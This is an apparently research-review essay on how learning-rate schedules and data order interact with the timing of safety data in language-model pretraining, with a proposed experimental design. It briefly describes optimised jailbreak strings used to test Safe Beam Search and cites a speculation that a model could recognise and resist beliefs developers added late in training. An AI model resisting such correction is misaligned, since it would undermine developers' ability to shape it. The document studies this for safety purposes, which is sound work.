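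How much data benefits from its position in training depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that models trained at a constant rate, or with the rate falling only to a tenth of its peak, strongly overfitted the end of their training data. When the rate fell to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end, as the single-weight formula would suggest for a long run.

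### What replaced the habit of saving the best data for last

By 2024, developers commonly saved their best data for the end of pretraining, when the learning rate was falling. In Llama 3, however, adding the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks at the end helped the model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final stage lasted only about three updates, at a tiny learning rate that fell to zero. The larger model may also have had less to gain from those problems.

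Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text. This advantage shrank as the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower final value.

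They also tried replacing decay with weight averaging, which combines the weights from several late checkpoints. Averaging reduces the noise from large steps without making the steps smaller. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Random order | Best data last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with weight averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 |

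Putting the best data last helped most when the learning rate was constant. The benchmark differences are small and fit this pattern less closely than the losses do, since sorting also helped somewhat under cosine decay. The best results came from combining sorted data, weight averaging and a milder decay, to about a third of the peak learning rate.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) showed that changing only the learning-rate schedule can reverse which data order works best. Its main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which a tenth, a quarter or nearly half were mathematics. For each amount, the researchers either saved all the mathematics for a final block or started it earlier and mixed it with web text.

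Mixing gave the lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, but the final block of pure mathematics did best when the rate stayed constant. If the rate falls linearly to zero, data in the last tenth of a run receives 1 percent of the summed learning rate, a tenth of what the same data would receive if spread evenly over the whole run.

The reversal also appeared in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For each arrangement of the data, results were best when the learning rate was still high as the mathematics began and was lowered only near the end. In all 19 sweeps, the best decay took up 10 to 40 percent of the period that contained mathematics.

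These experiments explain why extra curated data at the end of training helped with WSD but not with cosine in *Index SLM Technical Report*. In that report, the schedule alone hardly changed the final loss. A developer who compared schedules on uniform data could therefore conclude that the choice did not matter, although it strongly affects how much a model learns from data introduced late.

Batch size also matters, because smaller batches allow more updates from the same amount of text. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the batch size when curated data began and raised it again near the end. A 15-billion-parameter model trained this way on 108 billion tokens scored 1.7 points higher on average than one trained with a WSD schedule. In one regime of their theory, good data works equally well at any point in training if the batch size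 is adjusted to suit it.

The theory treats good data as a less noisy version of ordinary data, so a model would learn the same thing from either. Models learn behaviour from safety data that they may not learn from ordinary text at all, so the mathematics experiments are probably a better guide. But those experiments measured only the loss on the special data right after pretraining. None of this work tested whether a model behaved more safely, or whether the advantage lasted through post-training.

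### Sorting the whole corpus

If early text set the course of training, sorting the entire corpus should change how a model develops. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested this with Pythia, a family of openly documented language models. They trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the same text, in random order or sorted by one of three measures of linguistic difficulty: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on text in random order and text sorted by verb variety.

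To compare how the models developed, the researchers recorded 14 properties of the weights at successive checkpoints of the smallest models. They then fitted a statistical model that divided training into five phases. The models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the training data, and sorting the data mainly changed how long they spent in each phase.

Order did affect the smaller models. Random order gave noisier gradients in models of up to 70 million parameters, and the output layer degraded late in training in models of up to 160 million. The differences had narrowed by 410 million parameters. Some differences appear only in long runs, which may be why shorter studies missed them. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models with different curricula in *Beyond Random Sampling*, but on at most 100 billion tokens.

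When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order, it lost most of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of sorting mattered as well as the grouping of similar texts. Sorting by verb variety raised scores on one kind of grammatical judgement by about 9 points on average, but it did not help at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered scores on another kind by about 14 points.

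The shared phases are evidence against the idea that the first texts a model sees set it on a different course of training. But the phases describe the model's weights, not its behaviour, and were found only in models with 14 million parameters. Sorting the texts by difficulty also changed the point in training at which the models saw different sources, such as code and medical abstracts, so the effects may not come from difficulty itself.

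### How much each text moves the model towards its final weights

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured influence without choosing a particular test. For each update $\Delta_t$, they calculated how much closer it brought the weights $\theta_t$ to the weights $\theta^*$ at the end of training:

$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t) - \lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

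They divided this progress among the texts in each batch and applied the method to 18 Pythia training runs, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Until about step 70,000, at most around 1 percent of texts pushed the weights away from their final values, but near the end 8 to 10 percent did.

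Literature contributed relatively more early in training, science and computing contributed more later, and difficult texts contributed most in the middle. These patterns were broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds.

A training step can make a lot of progress towards the final weights even if later steps overwrite much of its effect, so the results do not establish that the middle of training counts most. In the single-weight example with a constant rate, suppose the weight starts at 0 and all ten samples equal 1. The first sample accounts for 28 percent of the progress and the last for 0.4 percent, but the last sample's share in the final weight is 2.6 times the first's.

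Nishida and colleagues link the middle peak to the "critical learning phase" described in earlier research on Pythia, when most benchmark scores improve. That name refers to rapid progress and does not imply that the effects are permanent. The measure also depends on distances between weights, which may not match differences in behaviour, so it cannot identify the best time to add safety data.

### Traces of when a model learned something

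Randomly shuffled training data allows a cleaner test of recency, because a text's position is unrelated to its content. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared each text's position in such data with the probability that trained Pythia and OLMo models assigned to it, and found that the models tended to assign higher probabilities to texts that came later in training.

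The trace remained detectable in most of the fine-tuned models the researchers tested, and in one OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of reshuffled training data. But it was faint, and they needed many thousands of texts to detect it. The correlation between position and probability was usually between 0.001 and 0.1, and even at 0.1, position explains only about 1 percent of the variation. Recency may matter more for safety data, which repeats the same lesson in many texts, but this study does not measure that.

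A model can also carry information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. Each set covered different people, referred to by invented names. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations whether a name came from the first set or the last. The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time, including on names left out of its training.

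After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still about 63 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent by chance. Differences in the model's confidence or the size of its activations could not fully explain the result. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old set again, the names in that set moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. The trace therefore mostly reflects the latest exposure, unlike a critical period, when the timing of the first exposure would matter.

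They also fine-tuned a model to say which of two training stages a name came from, and it was about 80 percent accurate on new names. They speculate that a model might use this information to recognise and resist beliefs that developers had added late. They did not observe this, and their experiments covered only fine-tuning on simple facts. The results show that a model can distinguish earlier training data from later data, but they don't show that it gives the later data more weight.

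### What a timing experiment must hold fixed

A test of when to add safety data needs the same design as a test for a critical period, with equal blocks of text added at different points and the same amount of training after each. The learning rate must also be the same for every block, which is impossible with a cosine schedule. If the schedule falls to zero, the rate a tenth of the way through the run is about 40 times the rate nine tenths of the way through. A late block would then need about 40 times as many tokens as an early one to receive the same summed learning rate, so the amounts of text would no longer be equal. Keeping the rate constant until after the last block avoids this problem. The batch size and the concentration of safety data should also be the same for every block. The concentration differed between Tice and colleagues' two late stages.

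The training after each block must have the same text, learning rates and number of tokens. In the single-weight model, the fraction of a sample's effect that remains is roughly $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the sum of the learning rates over all later steps. A hundred billion tokens at the peak rate would therefore overwrite much more than the same tokens at the end of a decay. Models with later blocks would also train for longer in total, so researchers would need controls without safety data for each training length.

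Post-training should also be identical, and the comparison should come after it, because a learning-rate schedule that produces a better base model can give worse results after fine-tuning, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found. A developer who only wants the best starting point under one fixed schedule can skip some of these controls, but the answer may not hold under another schedule.

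## The same safety data at four starting points

Sam and colleagues ran the most direct test of when safety data should enter training. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, adding the same kinds of safety data at different points. All the models used the architecture and training settings of SmolLM2, a family of small open models.

### Four starts and two mixtures

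Before its starting point, each model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. After that, it also trained on harmful web pages rewritten with context, refusals and moral lessons, following Maini and colleagues' recipe. Sam and colleagues tested this mixture on its own and with harmful text marked by warning tokens. A model with a starting point of 100 percent trained only on filtered text and never received the safety data.

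| Safety data starts at | Filtered text only | Training with safety data | Dose, compared with the earliest start | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 600 billion tokens | 100% | 37.2% |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens | 80% | 36.7% |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens | 40% | 35.6% |
| 100% | 600 billion tokens | none | 0% | 36.1% |

None of the four trained on ordinary unfiltered text. The study therefore compares safety data with filtering, not with standard pretraining.

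The researchers tested each model before and after instruction tuning, and again after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. They gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to continue, and they gave the tuned models harmful requests from four standard datasets.

The models also generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the ten most likely. Safe Beam Search uses the warning tokens to discard risky continuations.

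### The best start depended on how the model wrote its answers

The table shows which start gave the lowest rate of harmful answers.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak strings | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on filtered text was the least safe. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' result for filtering alone, and with Li, Chen and colleagues' finding that a model trained on some toxic text is easier to correct.

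The differences were clearest after benign fine-tuning. In their text, Sam and colleagues name a start at about 20 percent as the safest for ordinary sampling at that stage, but in a caption they give 0 or 20 percent, so those two models were probably about equally safe.

The jailbreak results for Safe Beam Search do not follow the pattern. A program spent 500 steps looking for a string of characters that would make each model begin its answer with "Sure". With Safe Beam Search, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted these strings much better than the model that started at 0 percent, which surprised the researchers. The program did not also try to suppress the warning tokens, as an attacker who knew how the search worked probably would, so the attack was not a full test of Safe Beam Search.

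Once safety data was introduced, it stayed in the mixture until the end of training. The models that first received it at 0 and 20 percent of training therefore had different mixtures only during the first 120 billion tokens, and those that first received it at 20 and 60 percent differed only during the next 240 billion. Under ordinary sampling, safety data in the last 240 billion tokens made the base model safer than filtering alone, but also including it in the first 120 billion had no clear further benefit.

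If this kind of data had a critical period at the very start of training, going without it for those 120 billion tokens should have done lasting harm. The results under ordinary sampling show no sign of that. But no model got safety data early and then stopped getting it, so the study cannot show whether the effects of early safety data last without reinforcement.

### Harmless requests and general ability

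A model can look safe simply because it refuses too much. Sam and colleagues checked for this by giving the models harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset and having another language model judge whether each answer complied and whether it was helpful. Under ordinary sampling, models that started seeing safety data at 0 or 20 percent of training complied slightly more often. With Safe Beam Search, models with earlier starts refused modestly more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers were helpful.

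Sam and colleagues suggest that early training makes the warning token a more accurate sign of danger, so the search discards fewer good answers. But given the extra refusals, some of the advantage of starting at 0 percent may come from the model being more cautious about everything. One could test this by adjusting the search until each model refused equally many harmless requests, then comparing how the models respond to harmful ones.

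Early safety data did not seem to reduce general ability. The model that started at 0 percent had the highest average in the first table, which covers question answering, common sense and mathematics. But the averages span only 1.6 percentage points, and the model that started at 60 percent scored below the one trained on filtered text alone, so I would not rank the models by these numbers.

### Recognising harmful text

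The researchers also tested how well the models distinguish harmful text from safe text internally. They trained a simple classifier on the last layer's activations at the end of each text, using 500 safe and 500 harmful examples. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful text above a random safe one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The texts were better separated when the safety data started earlier, and best when it started at 0 percent. The effect was slight without warning tokens and larger with them. The first and middle layers showed similar trends but separated the texts less well.

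Better recognition did not make the models write more safely. Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were the ones whose safety data started at 20 or 60 percent of training. Warning tokens also train almost exactly the skill that the classifier measures, and the model with the earliest start got the most of that training. The early start might still be useful to a developer who wants to monitor a model's activations, because monitoring requires only recognition.

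### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, concluded that adding safety data earlier generally gives more robust models. The second, from February, concluded that the best time to add it depends on the setting. Starting later can be better under ordinary sampling and against jailbreaks, while starting at 0 percent helps with Safe Beam Search.

The first version, from January, already had the main pattern of results. According to its captions, the middle starts were the safest for base and instruction-tuned models under ordinary sampling. Later changes were mostly to the interpretation. In places, "early" in the first version included even a start at 60 percent, and in that sense "earlier is better" means little more than that some safety data is better than none. According to the first version's abstract, refusals of harmless requests also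 did not increase, but there was a slight increase with Safe Beam Search according to one of its captions.

Despite the revision, Feng and colleagues (in May) and Minder and colleagues (in August) still cite the study for its January conclusion that earlier safety data works better. Readers of those citations would expect starting at 0 percent to work best throughout, but it did not in either version.

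### Three differences between the models

Introducing safety data later also means that the model gets less of it and spends longer in the first phase, training only on filtered text that contains little about harmful subjects. The study's results don't show which of these differences made a model safer, because the timing, the amount of safety data and the length of the first phase always changed together.

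The dose also depends on the learning rate schedule. Suppose the rate stays at its peak and then falls linearly to zero over the last tenth of the run. Safety data that starts at 60 percent of the run then gets 37 percent of the summed learning rate it would get if it started at 0 percent, which is close to the 40 percent of tokens it would get. With cosine decay to zero, it gets only 10 percent of the summed learning rate.

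The amount of safety data alone could explain the results with Safe Beam Search on plain requests, where the model with the most safety data did best. Sam and colleagues give a similar explanation, suggesting that an early start lets the model reinforce the link between the warning token and harmful text throughout pretraining, which amounts to more training on that link. The same number of warning tokens placed in the last 40 percent of the run might work just as well.

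For ordinary sampling, they suggest that very early safety data might interfere with basic learning and leave only shallow rules. The benchmark averages do not support this, since the model whose safety data started at 0 percent had the highest average.

### How far the reply about dose goes

Sam and colleagues reply to the objection about dose that safety did not rise steadily with the number of safety tokens, which suggests that timing matters as well. This is partly convincing, because if more safety data always helped and nothing else mattered, the model that started at 0 percent would have been the safest in every comparison. Under ordinary sampling, it was less safe than models that saw 80 or even 40 percent as much safety data.

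The reply does not rule out an explanation based only on amounts. Suppose that 40 percent of the full dose lowers the attack success rate by 18 percentage points, 80 percent lowers it by 19.5 points and the full dose lowers it by 20, and that filtered text lowers it by another half a point for every tenth of the run that contains only filtered text. The total reduction is then 21 points for the start at 60 percent, 20.5 for the start at 20 percent, 20 for the start at 0 percent and 5 for filtered text alone. As in the real base models, the middle starts lower the rate most and filtering alone lowers it least. But these reductions depend only on how much of each kind of data a model sees, so shuffling its training data would not change them.

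When the timing is fixed, adding more safety data can also stop helping. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes nine versions of a 120-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of documents meant to confine bad behaviour to contexts marked by a special token. The smallest amount had little effect, but larger amounts did not reliably strengthen the effect. One possible reason is that, beyond about 300 million tokens, the examples of bad behaviour become more salient to the model than the condition attached to them. Sam and colleagues' warning tokens also accompany harmful text, so they could conceivably have a similar limit.

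Chance is another possible explanation. The error bands for ordinary sampling show only the variation across five samples of each model's answers, and the study reports no repeated pretraining runs. If identical runs varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Small gaps between starts at 0, 20 and 60 percent could easily be noise. The poor result for filtered text is more credible because Maini and colleagues had already found much the same.

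### Equal amounts in opposite orders

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) kept the amount of safety data equal and changed only the order of training. They started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained one copy on 500 million tokens of filtered web text and then on 500 million tokens of safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. They trained another copy on the same two sets in the opposite order.

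Both copies went through the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then the same preference training for helpfulness. The preference training made them refuse less. The table shows the drop in refusals, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Order of the last billion tokens | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
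| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The safety text protected refusals only when it came last. In a related comparison, models that saw safety text in the final window behaved almost the same after instruction tuning as models that saw ordinary web text there, so a developer who tested them at that point would have missed the difference.

This could help explain Sam and colleagues' results. All three of their models with safety data trained on it until the end of training, so all three had whatever protection recent data gives. Going without safety data for the first 20 or 60 percent of training might then do little harm.

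The comparison measures recency, because the safety text that came first had an extra 500 million tokens of web text after it. It cannot show whether the model was more receptive at one point than another. Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three random seeds but did not repeat the pretraining. The model with safety text in its final window also refused more harmless requests than the one with web text there, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful their answers were.

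The protection was weaker in models that had already trained for longer. With a final window of 500 million tokens, the advantage of safety text over web text was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Models may become harder to change as they train, or 500 million tokens may be too small a share of a long run.

Minder and colleagues also matched the dose. To test the effect of benign fine-tuning, they trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples after post-training. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. The models with early reflections also got worse on the moral dilemmas but kept their lead. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought the success rate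 of harmful requests back to about 2 percent, so for refusals at least, a small amount of late safety data helped more than starting early.

### A design that would separate the factors

A fair comparison needs equal doses at equal concentrations, with the same training afterwards. Branching all the runs from one long run would provide this, and could use the same model size as Sam and colleagues' study:

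1. Train one model on filtered text at a constant learning rate. Save it just after the warm-up, and again after 120, 360 and 540 billion tokens.
2. Make two copies of each saved model. Train one on a block of 60 billion tokens that includes safety data, and the other on a block of the same length without it. Use the same blocks, batch size and learning rate at all four points.
3. Train every copy on the same further 60 billion tokens of filtered text, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end in the same way.
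4. Put every copy through the same post-training and the same benign fine-tuning, and test it at each stage.
5. Repeat everything, including the long run, from at least three sets of random starting weights.

The experiment compares the gap between the two copies in each pair across starting points. Both copies have trained for the same length of time, so the gap measures what the safety data added at that point. The same training follows every block, so the late blocks cannot have an advantage from being more recent.

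If the gap is largest for the first block, early safety data has an advantage, and training longer on filtered text at the end would show whether that advantage lasts. If the gap is larger for the later blocks, that would support the idea that a model should learn language first. If the gaps are about equal, timing matters mainly because it changes how much safety data the model sees and what it trains on afterwards.

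Two additions would address the remaining differences. One is to repeat the experiment with unfiltered text in the long training run, to test whether the absence of harmful subjects matters. The other is to vary the size of the safety block at one checkpoint, to test whether adding more safety data can stop helping or do harm.

The tests should also cover more than one strength of fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues varied the learning rate of the last stage and compared how much of the earlier training was kept by models that performed equally well on the new task. Here, that would mean comparing the harmful answers of models that had become equally good at mathematics. Otherwise a model could look more robust just because it had learned less from the fine-tuning.

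The basic design requires about 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining per repeat, or 4.5 trillion for three repeats. That is 7.5 times as many tokens as in one of Sam and colleagues' runs. Each of their runs took 32 H100 processors six to seven days, so three repeats would need just under 40,000 processor-hours. Using unfiltered text as well would double that.
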